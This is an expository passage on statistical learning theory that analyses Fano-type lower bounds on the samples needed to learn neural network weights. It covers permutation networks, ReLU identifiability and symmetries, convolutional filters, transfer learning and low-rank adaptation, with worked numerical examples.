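### The comparison with upper bounds

Yang and Honorio compare their lower bound with four earlier upper bounds. All four are *generalization bounds*, which limit how much worse a trained network can do on new data than on its training sample.

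Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, work with the *margin*, the gap between a network's score for the correct class and its highest score for any other class. With high probability, the error rate on new data is at most the fraction of training examples with margin below γ, plus a term of order

B·R/(γ√n),

ignoring logarithms. Here B is the root-mean-square length of the inputs, and R is a measure of the size of the weights. To compute R, take the *spectral norm* of each matrix, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and multiply these norms together. Then multiply by a correction that depends on the sum of the lengths of each matrix's rows or columns.

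For the permutation layers, every spectral norm is 1, and the row lengths add up to r + (p − r)c, which is less than r + 1 by the choice of c. R is therefore of order d^(3/2)·r. Transposing the matrices and applying them in the opposite order gives a network from x to y, as in the theorem, with the same values.

Yang and Honorio report d^(3/2)·r as the sample size that follows from this bound. The correct order is its square, d³r², because the error term shrinks only like 1/√n. The original theorem is easy to misread because it divides by n, but its numerator contains the norm of all the inputs taken together, which grows like √n. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) writes the square root explicitly. Another figure in the comparison, p^(d/6), has a similar problem, because the formula behind it implies 4^(d−1)·p^((d−1)/3).

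The correction affects the comparison. With p = 100, r = 50 and d = 10, d^(3/2)·r is about 1,580, which is less than dr log r + p (about 2,060), but the corrected expression is 2.5 million, which is far greater.

*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) reaches a similar bound with a different method. It adds Gaussian noise to the trained weights, small enough that no output is likely to change by more than a quarter of the margin. If the weights tolerate more noise, they need less precision, and the distribution of noisy weights has a smaller KL divergence from a Gaussian that could be chosen before seeing any data. A smaller divergence gives a tighter bound on the gap between training and test error. The KL divergence here is between distributions of weights, rather than distributions of data as in Fano's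 method.

The *Frobenius norm* of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is about √r for a permutation layer. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) gave a bound that multiplies the layers' Frobenius norms, with a further factor of two for each layer. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) reduced the dependence on depth. Its basic bound also multiplies these norms but replaces the factors of two with a single √d, where d is the number of layers.

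The next table gives the four bounds for the permutation layers, omitting logarithms and a common factor of (B/(γε))², where ε is the acceptable gap in error.

| Upper bound | Order of n | p = 100, r = 50, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues | d³r² | 2.5 million |
| Neyshabur and colleagues, 2017 | d³pr | 5 million |
| Golowich and colleagues | d·r^d | 10^18 |
| Neyshabur and colleagues, 2015 | 4^d·r^d | 10^23 |

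For these layers, an older kind of bound based on the VC dimension does better than any of the norm-based bounds. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a family of networks can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks it is of order d²p² up to logarithms, which is one million here, and the bound has no margin factor. Norm-based bounds do better when the weight matrices are close to low rank, but these matrices are far from low rank because they pass 50 of 100 directions at full strength.

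Even with the right exponents, the gap between 388 and 2.5 million is hard to interpret, because the lower bound is for identifying every weight, whereas the upper bounds are for predicting labels. A network can predict well with weights quite unlike the true ones, so a prediction bound below 388 would not have contradicted the theorem. Nor does any of these upper bounds guarantee that the weights can be recovered from 2.5 million examples. Yang and Honorio's separate lower bound for excess risk, of order r log r + p, is more comparable to the upper bounds.

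Bartlett and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on a standard set of small photographs. The weights kept growing throughout training, but the distribution of margins converged once it was divided by the measure of weight size.

The sample sizes needed for generalization and for exact recovery can also scale differently with the size of the network. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a generalization bound that depends on the Frobenius norm of the first layer and the spectral norms of the others, but not on the width or the number of inputs. The sample size it implies can be exponential in the squared norm but stays finite as p grows. For exact recovery in the permutation class, each additional input adds an unknown sign and raises the lower bound by σ²(log 2)/4, or about 0.17 examples at σ²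 = 1.

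## Weights that no amount of data can identify

More data helps an observer choose between two weight settings only if the settings give the data different distributions. The usual calculation with Fano's inequality does not detect settings that give the same distribution, as the example of a million hypotheses showed.

A simple count shows how much they matter. Suppose M equally likely hypotheses fall into K groups, and all the hypotheses within a group give the same distribution of data. A group of s hypotheses contains the true one with probability s/M. Even an observer who knows the right group will pick the right member with probability only 1/s. Each group therefore adds at most 1/M to the chance of success, and

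P(G = V) ≤ K/M

at every sample size. In a network with hidden layers, K can be far smaller than M.

### Reordering and rescaling hidden units

Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a different list of weights but the same function. A layer of 50 units has 50!, or about 3 · 10^64, possible orders.

ReLU units can also be rescaled. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number λ multiplies its output by λ, because max(0, λz) = λ max(0, z). Dividing its outgoing weights by λ cancels the change. With λ = 2, for example, incoming weights of 2 and −1 become 4 and −2, the bias doubles, and an outgoing weight of 4 becomes 2. λ can be chosen separately for each hidden unit, so infinitely many weight settings produce the same function. For a tanh unit, flipping the signs of the bias and all incoming and outgoing weights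 leaves the function unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

If the inputs range over the whole input space and their distribution does not depend on the weights, unlimited data determine the function the network computes but nothing else about its weights. No sample can then distinguish two settings of the weights that differ only by reordering hidden units or by rescaling that leaves the function unchanged.

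These symmetries usually have little effect on the size of a Fano bound. For example, a network with 150 inputs, 75 hidden units, hidden weights of ±1 and equal output weights takes 11,250 bits to specify its hidden weights. Reordering the units gives up to 75! settings that compute the same function, so specifying only the function takes about 363 fewer bits, a 3 percent reduction. But the chance of identifying the exact weight setting is at most about 1/75!, or 4 · 10^(−110), whatever the sample size. A sensible goal for such a network is to recover the weights up to the order of the units.

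### When the function determines the rest

Mathematicians have asked since the early 1990s whether a network's function determines its weights up to these symmetries. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) summarizes the early results. In 1992 Sussmann studied networks with sigmoidal units, whose output rises smoothly between two limits. He linked the remaining ambiguity to superfluous units. For example, if two units have identical incoming weights, one unit could replace both, and only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the function. He also gave conditions under which the smallest network for a function is unique. In 1994 Fefferman gave conditions under which the function of a deep tanh network determines both its architecture and its weights, up to the standard symmetries.

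ReLU networks need a different argument, based on the creases where the flat pieces of their functions meet. A first-layer unit with weights w and bias b switches on or off where w·x + b = 0, so the position of its crease fixes w and b up to a common factor. A second-layer unit's crease bends where it crosses the crease of a first-layer unit, and the bend depends on the connection between the two units. In 2020 Rolnick and Kording used this geometry to work back from the function to the weights.

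Later results established for which architectures this can succeed. In 2020, Phuong and Lampert studied networks whose layers never get wider from input to output, with at least two inputs and two units in each hidden layer. They proved that every such architecture has an open set of weight settings that are identifiable, up to reordering and rescaling, among *generic* settings. Generic settings exclude accidental alignments and cancellations. An open set contains a small region around each of its members, so the identifiable settings are not isolated examples. Grigsby and colleagues proved a similar result in 2023 for networks whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the input. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) concerns conditions on the weights themselves that are sufficient for identifiability.

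Grillo and Montúfar removed most of these restrictions. They proved that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and two units in each hidden layer has an open set of settings that are identifiable among all settings, not only among generic ones. The functions such an architecture can compute therefore form a family whose dimension is the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. For example, a network with ten inputs, five hidden units and one output has 61 weights, but its function can change in only 56 independent directions because the five rescaling factors don't affect it.

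An open set can still be a small part of weight space. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) found that the amount of redundancy varies across this space. Results for the least redundant weight settings therefore do not show that a typical setting is identifiable.

### Redundancy beyond the standard symmetries

The location of a crease does not determine on which side its unit is active. Reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias replaces max(0, z) with max(0, −z), which has the same crease. The two functions differ by z. If several units change sign and the resulting changes in the output add up to a constant, adjusting the output bias can cancel that constant and leave the network's function unchanged.

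Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example with two inputs and three hidden units:

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) + max(0, −x₁ − 1) + max(0, −x₂ − 1) − 6,

max(0, −x₁ − x₂ + 2) + max(0, x₁ + 1) + max(0, x₂ + 1) − 10.

The two formulas agree for every input, though reordering and rescaling cannot turn one into the other. The three differences add up to (x₁ + x₂ − 2) + (−x₁ − 1) + (−x₂ − 1) = −4, and the output bias changes by the same amount. The example also meets the conditions of an earlier lemma that was supposed to rule out such cases. However, Ramakrishnan proves that the weights of any network with one hidden layer can be changed by an arbitrarily small amount so that only the standard symmetries remain.

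Deeper networks can have redundancy that small changes to the weights do not remove. From the second hidden layer on, a unit's inputs are outputs of ReLUs, so they are never negative. A unit whose incoming weights and bias are all positive is therefore always on and produces no crease of its own. Suppose two such units feed a single output with weights +1 and −1. Adding the same positive number to corresponding incoming weights of both units changes what each unit computes, but the changes cancel at the output. After a small change to all the weights, both units are still always on, and a similar adjustment still leaves the output the same.

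Removing superfluous units does not always make the weights identifiable. Grillo and Montúfar construct an open set of weight settings in which no unit is removable, yet the weights can vary continuously without changing the network's function.

Some ambiguities appear only when layers are combined. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) describes networks with two hidden layers in which a first-layer crease can disappear from the final function. If no second-layer unit is active anywhere on the crease, the output may contain no information about where the crease lies. The paper also constructs networks in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable up to the standard symmetries, but the whole network is not. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether two weight settings compute the same function, for generic weights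 in a family of networks with a narrow layer. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives an example of a one-hidden-layer network and a two-hidden-layer network that compute the same function, so even the number of layers can be ambiguous.

A finite sample leaves even more ambiguity, because many functions can agree on the observed inputs. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) studies when finitely many inputs are enough to determine the weights up to reordering and rescaling. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) measured the ambiguity in a network with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units, trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They looked for changes to one layer at a time that leave the outputs unchanged on 10,000 of the images.

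The network has 67,210 weights, fewer than the 100,000 numbers its ten outputs give on 10,000 images. Yet late in training, between 16 and 64 percent of the dimensions in the weights of the second and third hidden layers could change without affecting those outputs, as long as no unit switched on or off. In the second layer, most of this freedom arises because a ReLU unit's incoming weights affect the output only for images on which the unit is active. Unlike a reordering of the hidden units, changes of this kind can be detected with new images.

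### Counting the distinguishable permutation networks

In the permutation network of Yang and Honorio, whose d layers each rearrange the first r of p coordinates and shrink the others by a factor c, reordering accounts for almost all of the hypotheses. The data depend on the weights only through the mean vector

μ = W_d ⋯ W₂ W₁ u.

μ stays the same if the first r units after any of the first d − 1 layers are reordered and the next layer undoes the change. Each of these d − 1 layers allows r! orders, so at least (r!)^(d−1) weight settings give each value of μ.

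There are no others when r is below p. The first r entries of u then all have different magnitudes, so μ shows where each entry has moved and which sign it has. This determines u and the product of the layers. (When r = p, the two smallest entries of u have the same magnitude, and each group is twice as large.) The (r!)^d · 2^p hypotheses therefore form only K = r! · 2^p distinguishable groups, and the chance of exact recovery is at most

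K/M = 1/(r!)^(d−1).

For r = 3 and d = 2, the first layer can put its three coordinates in any of six orders, and for each order exactly one second layer gives the required product. No estimator can recover both layers correctly with probability above 1/6, even with unlimited data. For the ten-layer example with p = 100 and r = 50, the upper limit on this probability is about 10^(−580).

Whenever d and r are both at least 2, the error probability is at least 1/2 for any number of examples. Yang and Honorio's exact-recovery theorem is still true, but in the ten-layer example with noise variance σ² = 1, it establishes this bound only for n up to 388. The term dr log r in their bound grows with depth because it counts weight settings that no data could separate.

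Fano's inequality can reveal part of the problem if the bound on the information takes the groups into account. The sample carries at most log K = 217.8 nats about the weights, while the log-cardinality is 1,554. The error probability is therefore at least 1 − (217.8 + 0.7)/1,554, or 86 percent, for every n. The usual bound of 2n/σ² nats doesn't show this limit because it keeps growing with n.

Yang and Honorio acknowledge that different weights can give the same distribution of data and that their class "inevitably has this issue as well". They argue that the settings with the same μ as the truth are a tiny part of the class. In the ten-layer example, their fraction is about 10^(−95). But exact recovery depends on the number of these settings, which is about 10^580. Yang and Honorio address the ambiguity only in a separate theorem on prediction and leave the exact-recovery theorem unchanged.

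### The bound for excess risk

Yang and Honorio address this with Duchi and Wainwright's distance-based inequality, which counts an estimate as correct if it is close enough to the true value. They define the distance between two weight settings as 0 if they are identical, 1 if they differ but have the same μ, and 2 if their values of μ differ. With a tolerance of 1, any setting with the right μ counts as correct. Every neighborhood then contains (r!)^(d−1) settings, and log(r! · 2^p) replaces the log-cardinality of the class in the inequality. This gives the same result as applying the ordinary inequality to the distinguishable values of μ.

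Every estimator therefore has probability at least 1/2 of getting μ wrong when

n ≤ σ²(log r! + p log 2 − log 4)/4.

The bound is of order r log r + p and no longer depends on depth. For p = 100, r = 50, d = 10 and σ² = 1, it is 54 examples, the same as for a one-layer network.

A wrong estimate of μ leads to worse predictions. Yang and Honorio predict the label of x from the sign of μ̂ᵀx, where μ̂ is the estimated mean. Any μ̂ in the class other than μ has positive excess risk. Their theorem states that, for n up to the bound above, the excess risk exceeds a certain positive amount with probability at least 1/2.

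For the ten-layer example, the theorem's formula guarantees an excess risk of only about 2.6 · 10^(−65). In Yang and Honorio's definition, noise also enters before the first layer, so each of the first r coordinates of x has noise of variance (d + 1)σ², which is 11 here. The extra noise raises the error rate with the true μ slightly, to about 38.2 percent. The guaranteed excess risk is so small because the best wrong guess reverses only the sign of the last entry of u, which is already small and which the ten layers shrink by a further factor of 51^10.

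A much worse estimate would still predict well. Suppose μ̂ has the ten largest entries of u in the right places with the right signs, and everything else as wrong as the class allows. Its excess risk is at most about 0.02 percentage points. Under the theorem's criterion, this estimate is a failure, as is any other that is not exactly right.

Yang and Honorio extend the result to estimators that can return any weights, including those outside the class. Their proof assumes that every wrong μ has positive excess risk, which is false in this wider setting. Doubling u doubles μ but does not change the sign of μᵀx, so the predictions stay the same. Some vectors outside the class predict slightly better than μ, because the predictor does not account for the lower noise in the last p − r coordinates. The theorem for estimators confined to the class does not have this problem.

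### Testing the bound on the weakest sign

The two-point method gives a direct check on the figure of 54 examples. Yang and Honorio do not carry out this comparison, but it follows from their definitions. Suppose the observer already knows every layer and every sign in u except the last one. The two remaining hypotheses differ only in the mean of the last coordinate of x, which is plus or minus

c^d/2^((p−1)/2)

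when y = +1. With c = 1/51, the squared distance between the two means is about 4.5 · 10^(−64). The noise variance in this coordinate is almost exactly 1, so one example has a KL divergence of

D ≈ 2.2 · 10^(−64) nats.

The best test averages y times the last coordinate over the examples and checks the sign of the average. Its error probability is Φ(−√(nD/2)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With 54 examples, the test is practically no better than a coin toss. Reducing the error probability to 10 percent takes about 1.5 · 10^64 examples.

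Other signs besides the last are also weak, so getting all of μ right is somewhat harder. The noise is independent across coordinates, so the chance of getting all the signs in the last 50 coordinates right is the product of the chances for each sign. This product reaches 1/2 at about 6 · 10^63 examples. At that sample size, errors in the order and signs of the first 50 coordinates are negligible. The Fano bound of 54 is therefore too low by a factor of about 10^62.

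The bound is so loose because it applies the same maximum rate, 2 nats per example, to all 217.8 nats that specify μ. But the largest entries of u provide almost all the information in the first examples, and the last sign provides almost none. Revealing everything except the hardest part to the observer gives a much higher bound, as it did for weak signals in sparse regression.

The difference also affects how the sample size depends on the required accuracy. Yang and Honorio restate their lower bound in terms of the guaranteed excess risk ε. The bound is of order log(1/ε) · log log(1/ε) when the depth is fixed and r is proportional to p. But ε and D both shrink in proportion to the square of the weakest entry of μ, so at fixed depth the number of examples needed to learn the last sign is proportional to 1/ε. In the ten-layer example, reaching an error probability of 10 percent takes about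 0.38/ε examples.

Useful predictions need far less data. An observer who knows nothing about the class can estimate μ by averaging y·x over the sample. If we ignore small random fluctuations, about 2,800 examples bring the error rate of this estimate within one percentage point of the error rate for the true μ, even though most of the small entries of μ are still unknown.

### Why depth still matters

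The bound of 2/σ² nats per example includes only the noise from the last layer. Using the exact covariance, which Yang and Honorio calculate in their proof, gives a sharper result. The first r coordinates have noise of variance (d + 1)σ². The other coordinates have less noise, but the layers have also shrunk their signal by a factor of c^d. For r below p, c is at most 1/2, and the divergence between any two hypotheses satisfies

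D ≤ 2/((d + 1)σ²).

In the ten-layer example, this divides the information per example by 11 and raises the minimum sample size from 54 to 595.

Choosing a better reference distribution improves the bound by another factor of four. Instead of comparing the hypotheses with one another, compare each of them with a normal distribution that has mean zero and the same covariance for both labels. Two values of μ can be a distance of 2 apart, but each is at most 1 from zero. The information per example is then at most 1/(2(d + 1)σ²) nats, and every estimator gets μ wrong with probability at least 1/2 when

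n ≤ (d + 1)σ²(log r! + p log 2 − log 4).

This is of order d(r log r + p), so the factor of d returns and now multiplies p as well. The bound concerns only μ, which the data can identify. It also applies to positive excess risk for estimators restricted to the class.

The table compares the two bounds for p = 100, r = 50 and σ² = 1. The last column comes from the calculation above, not from Yang and Honorio's paper.

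| Layers d | Weight settings | Distinguishable groups | Best chance of exact recovery | Exact-recovery bound of Yang and Honorio | Sharper bound for μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^95 | 10^95 | 1 | 54 | 432 |
| 2 | 10^159 | 10^95 | 3 · 10^(−65) | 91 | 649 |
| 10 | 10^675 | 10^95 | 10^(−580) | 388 | 2,380 |
| 100 | 10^6,478 | 10^95 | 10^(−6,384) | 3,728 | 21,857 |

The number of distinguishable groups is the same in every row, so a deeper network in this class has no more values of μ for the observer to choose between. It requires more data because every layer adds noise, so each example carries less information. If the noise in each layer were reduced in proportion to 1/(d + 1), keeping the total at σ² in the first r coordinates, the factor of d + 1 in the sharper bound would disappear.

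## Convolutional filters and weights transferred between tasks

A convolutional layer applies the same short list of weights, called a *filter*, at many places in its input. Many image-recognition networks use such layers. A common explanation for their success is that a network with fewer weights needs fewer examples. *How Many Samples are Needed to Estimate a Convolutional or Recurrent Neural Network?* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proved a version of this claim for simple linear networks.

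### One filter applied across the input

The input has d numbers and the filter w has m. The filter moves along the input in steps of s numbers, called the *stride*. At each position j it covers a stretch x⁽ʲ⁾ of m inputs, and the network computes the weighted sum w·x⁽ʲ⁾. The output adds up the results from all positions:

y = Σ w·x⁽ʲ⁾ + noise, summed over positions j,

where the noise has variance σ². There is no nonlinear activation, so the output is just a weighted sum of the d inputs. If the positions do not overlap, the list of d weights is the filter repeated d/m times. In a fully connected model all d weights could differ.

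Du and colleagues measure error by the root-mean-square difference between the noiseless outputs of the true and the estimated network on new inputs. For Gaussian inputs and noise, they prove that the worst-case expected error of every estimator is at least of order σ√(m/n). Least squares achieves this rate up to a factor of √(log d). Reaching an error of ε therefore requires on the order of σ²m/ε² examples, compared with σ²d/ε² for the fully connected model.

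Generalization bounds like those for the permutation network would give a sample size here that is of order 1/ε⁴ and grows with the size of the weights. Du and colleagues avoid both problems, but they assume that a network of the right form produced the labels.

### Packing filters in a small ball

Du and colleagues prove their lower bound with a lemma from Alexandre Tsybakov's statistics textbook. The lemma is closely related to Fano's inequality and compares every hypothesis with a single reference. Fano's inequality itself gives the same rate in a few steps.

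Suppose the positions do not overlap and the inputs are independent standard normal variables. Let the distance between two filters be the root-mean-square difference between their outputs. The squared distance is then (d/m)·‖w − w′‖², because each weight acts on d/m inputs.

1. Pick any filter w₀ and consider the ball of all filters within distance R of it. Add filters from this ball to a list, keeping them at least R/2 apart, until no more fit. Balls of radius R/2 around the listed filters then cover the whole ball. Each has only 2^(−m) of its volume, so the list contains at least 2^m filters, and its log-cardinality is at least m log 2.
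2. The divergence between any listed filter and w₀ is at most R²/(2σ²) nats per example. With w₀ as the reference, n examples carry at most nR²/(2σ²) nats.
3. Set R² = σ²(m − 2) log 2/n. By Fano's inequality, every estimator then names the wrong filter with probability at least 1/2.
4. By the rounding argument, a wrong name implies a miss of at least R/4. The expected squared error is therefore at least R²/32, or σ²(m − 2) log 2/(32n).

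The ball must shrink as n grows, because otherwise enough data would distinguish the filters. In the permutation class the hypotheses stay at fixed distances, so the bound does not give the rate at which the error falls as n grows. Here w₀ can also be any filter, so hard cases exist throughout the weight space, not only in an artificially chosen region.

For the fully connected model, the ball has d dimensions and contains at least 2^d hypotheses. The information per example stays the same because R already measures differences in the output, so weight sharing changes the bound only by replacing d with m in the log-cardinality.

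For example, suppose d = 1,024, m = 16 and σ = 1, and the expected squared error must be at most 0.01. For Gaussian inputs, least squares with m unknown weights has an expected squared error of exactly σ²m/(n − m − 1), which gives the last row of the table.

| | Shared filter | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown weights | 16 | 1,024 |
| Log-cardinality (nats) | 11.1 | 710 |
| Minimum n from Fano's inequality | 31 | 2,214 |
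| n that least squares needs | 1,617 | 103,425 |

The Fano bound is about 50 times too low in both columns, but it captures most of the effect of sharing. Sharing helps even more if the goal is to learn the filter itself. Each weight acts on 64 inputs, so the squared error in the weights is 1/64 of the squared error in the output. Least squares needs 42 examples to reduce the total squared error of the 16 weights to 0.01.

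### Learned output weights and recurrent networks

In a second model, the network multiplies the result at each position by a separate unknown output weight for that position, then adds the products. As in a ReLU network, rescaling can change the weights without changing the function, which is one reason Du and colleagues measure prediction error rather than error in the weights.

The lower bound for this model is of order σ√((m + d/s)/n), which again grows with the square root of the number of unknown weights. The proof treats the two layers separately. If only the first output weight is nonzero, the m filter weights can vary freely. If only the first filter weight is nonzero, the roughly d/s output weights can vary freely. The larger of these two numbers is at least half their sum, so the larger of the two resulting bounds has the stated order. Least squares matches the bound up to a logarithmic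 factor when the stride is a fixed fraction of the filter length. In the example with 1,024 inputs and 64 separate positions, the network has 80 unknown weights.

Du and colleagues compared this network with an ordinary linear predictor in simulations with d = 64 and m = 8. At stride 1, the convolutional network has 65 weights, one more than the linear predictor, and the two performed about equally well. At strides of 4 and 8, it has 23 and 16 weights, and it performed better than the linear predictor.

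A *recurrent* network shares weights across time instead of across positions. In the linear version that Du and colleagues study, the network reads d numbers at each of L steps and keeps a hidden state h of r numbers. It updates the state by

h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t,

and outputs the sum of the entries of the final state, plus noise. The lower bound on the error is of order σ√(min{rd, Ld}/n). To prove it, they give the hidden units different rates of forgetting. With a suitable B, such a network can weight the inputs from the last r steps in any way at all, so rd numbers can vary freely. For d = L = 50 and r = 5, that is 250 numbers, compared with 2,500 for a fully connected model that reads the whole sequence at once. The upper bound agrees up to logarithms when r is at most of order L and L is at most of order d.

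### Replacing the linear activation

The first model has no nonlinear activation, so it cannot reliably detect a pattern that may occur at any position. If a pattern appears at one position and its negative at another, their contributions cancel. Adding more filters doesn't help, because several linear filters act like a single filter equal to their sum. Du and colleagues left the case of nonlinear activations open, and considered it difficult even without convolution.

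Cao and Gu (2019), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Learning One-hidden-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, extended the upper bound to ReLU, tanh and other increasing activation functions. Their network has one filter, k non-overlapping positions and learned output weights. Their algorithm resembles gradient descent on the squared error but replaces the derivative of the activation function with a constant. For Gaussian inputs and a suitable starting point, which random initialization can provide, the filter's error falls to order √((m + k)/n), up to logarithmic factors. The error in the output weights falls at the same rate if the activation averages zero on Gaussian inputs, as tanh does. For ReLU, the bound on that error is larger by a factor that grows with k.

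Cao and Gu conclude that their algorithm is optimal because it matches the lower bound for linear networks. That bound does not automatically apply to ReLU networks, which do not include the linear ones. In *Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning*, Mousavi Kalan, Fabian and colleagues (2020) calculate the mean squared difference between the outputs of two ReLU units with weight vectors w and w′ and standard normal inputs. This difference always lies between ¼‖w − w′‖² and ½‖w − w′‖², which makes the linear bound easy to adapt to ReLU networks.

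Distances between ReLU filters therefore differ from distances between linear filters by at most a constant factor. If only one output weight is nonzero, the packing argument gives a minimum squared error of σ²(m − 2) log 2/(64n), half the linear bound. If the filter is known, the network is linear in its k output weights, and the original argument applies with k in place of m. The rate for one filter and one hidden layer therefore does not depend on the activation being linear. Neither argument covers networks with several filters or more hidden layers.

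### Source and target tasks

*Transfer learning* uses data from a source task to improve performance on a target task that has few examples of its own. The two tasks' weights are similar but not identical, and the benefit depends on how similar they are.

In the linear model of Mousavi Kalan and colleagues, a task has a weight matrix W and produces outputs y = Wx plus noise of variance σ² in each output. The observer has n_S examples from the source task, with weights W_S, and n_T examples from the target task, with weights W_T. The inputs are Gaussian, and their covariance can differ between the tasks. The *transfer distance* is

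ρ = ‖(W_S − W_T) Σ_T^(1/2)‖_F,

where Σ_T is the covariance of the target inputs and ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm. It equals the root-mean-square difference between the noiseless outputs of the two tasks on target inputs. The observer knows that this distance is at most Δ.

Let D be the number of unknown target weights minus one, and assume that D is at least 20 and that Σ_T has full rank. Let r_S be the largest ratio, over all directions, of the variance of the source inputs to that of the target inputs. r_S equals 1 if the source and target inputs have the same distribution. The worst-case expected squared error on the target task exceeds the unavoidable noise by at least the following amount.

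| Distance limit | Lower bound on squared error |
|---|---|
| Large: Δ² ≥ σ²D log 2/n_T | σ²D/(256 n_T) |
| Moderate: between the other two | (Δ²/100)·(1 − 0.8 n_T Δ²/(σ²D)) |
| Small: Δ² < σ²D/(2,025(r_S n_S + n_T)) | Δ²/1,000 + 6σ²D/(1,000(r_S n_S + n_T)) |

The number of source examples appears only in the last row. At a large or moderate distance, even unlimited source data cannot reduce the error below a positive limit.

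The proof applies Fano's inequality to two packings. Given the hypothesis, the two samples are independent, so they carry at most n_S c_S + n_T c_T nats of information about it, where c_S and c_T are the most that one source example and one target example can carry. In the first packing, only the target weights vary between hypotheses, so source examples carry no information and c_S = 0. If Δ is large, the packing can use whatever radius gives the best bound, and the result is the usual rate for target data alone. If Δ is moderate, it limits the radius, and the bound is roughly proportional to Δ². In the second packing, the source weights vary too, and each hypothesis's target weights stay close to its source weights. Both samples are then informative, and their sizes add in the denominator of the bound.

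Suppose there are 200 inputs and 30 outputs, which gives 6,000 weights, with σ = 1 and the same input distribution for both tasks. With 1,000 target examples and 100,000 source examples, the bounds compare with simple uses of least squares as follows.

| Distance Δ | Lower bound | Error of least squares | Data that least squares uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00036 | 0.060 | Both samples |
| 1 | 0.0087 | 1.06 | Source only |
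| 5 | 0.023 | 7.5 | Target only |

The lower bounds are 120 to 320 times smaller than these errors, but they change with distance in a similar way. At Δ = 1, more source data could reduce the least-squares error only from 1.06 to 1, because the source weights are wrong for the target task.

Mousavi Kalan and colleagues also cover two kinds of ReLU network with one hidden layer. If only the output weights are unknown, the bound has the same form as in the linear model. If only the hidden weights are unknown, the bound includes the square of the smallest singular value of the output matrix V as a factor. This factor is zero when there are fewer outputs than hidden units, because some changes in the hidden units then cancel in the output. The bound is therefore informative only for networks with at least as many outputs as hidden units, and such networks are unusual in practice.

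### Experiments with related tasks

To test the transfer distance on real data, Mousavi Kalan and colleagues made five small image-classification tasks from ImageNet, each with 2,000 images in five classes. The source task was identifying cat breeds. A network pretrained on ImageNet turned the images into features, and a small network with one hidden layer classified them. All the small networks had the same fixed output layer and initial hidden weights, which made their trained weights easier to compare.

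| Target task | Distance from cat breeds | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 11.62 | 0.210 |
| Big cats | 12.35 | 0.183 |
| Butterflies | 13.48 | 0.165 |
| Planes | 16.41 | 0.170 |

The distances follow the intuitive order. Mousavi Kalan and colleagues then trained a network only on cat breeds and measured its loss on the other tasks. The loss increased with distance across big cats, butterflies and planes, in that order. Dog breeds, the closest task, had a higher loss than butterflies, which they attribute to the higher noise level of the dog-breed task. However, the test is weak because the tasks have different classes, so the choice of which dog breed shares an output with which cat breed is arbitrary. A different pairing could change both the distance and the loss.

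They also simulated the linear model with 200 inputs, 30 outputs and 50 target examples. For a target task very close to the source, the error kept falling as they added source examples. For a distant one, the error soon leveled off. In another simulation, with 300 source and 20 target examples, they moved the source weights gradually away from the target weights. The error first grew with the square of the distance and then leveled off, as the bound predicts. They used a validation set to choose how much weight to give the source data, which could be zero. A network with 30 ReLU units and one output behaved similarly, although the theorem gives no useful bound for that architecture.

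Later work uses the same pair of packings for other kinds of shared structure. *Transfer Learning for Matrix Completion* (2025) applies them to low-rank matrices with most entries missing. *Joint-Sparse Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Multi-Output Regression* (2026) applies them to regressions where only a few inputs matter.

### Fine-tuning with a low-rank change

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) is a widely used way to fine-tune a large pretrained model for a new task. It freezes a pretrained d × d weight matrix W₀ and learns only a change BA, where B is d × r, A is r × d and r is much smaller than d. LoRA limits the rank of the change between tasks, whereas the transfer distance limits its size.

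*Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (Arunan J, 2026) uses Fano's inequality to prove a lower bound for a linear version of this problem. Each input is a d × d matrix X of independent standard normal numbers. The output is the sum of the products of matching entries of X and W₀ + BA, plus noise of variance σ². If the true change BA has rank r, every estimator restricted to rank-r changes has a worst-case expected squared error of at least order σ²rd/n, where n is the number of examples. Negahban and Wainwright proved a closely related bound for low-rank matrices in 2011.

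The packing fixes the columns of B as perpendicular unit vectors and varies only the signs of the entries of A, which all have the same magnitude. A standard result from coding theory gives a set of sign patterns, any two of which differ in a constant fraction of the rd entries. The logarithm of the number of patterns in this set is proportional to rd. As with filters, the information per example depends only on the distance between two changes.

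With B fixed, the output is linear in the rd entries of A, so the steps used for the filter also apply, with rd in place of m. For d = 4,096, r = 8 and σ = 1, an expected squared error of 0.01 requires at least about 71,000 examples. The same calculation for an unrestricted change to all 16.8 million entries gives about 36 million examples. The observer knows W₀ exactly, so the amount of pretraining data does not affect the bound. The reduction from 36 million to 71,000 comes entirely from the assumption that the true change has low rank.

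No comparable bound is available for the weights of an attention layer, the part of a language model that combines information from different words. In *Minimax Rates for Learning Pairwise Interactions in Attention-Style Models*, Zucker, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound for a simplified attention layer, but the hypotheses in their proof share the same weight matrix and differ only in the activation function.

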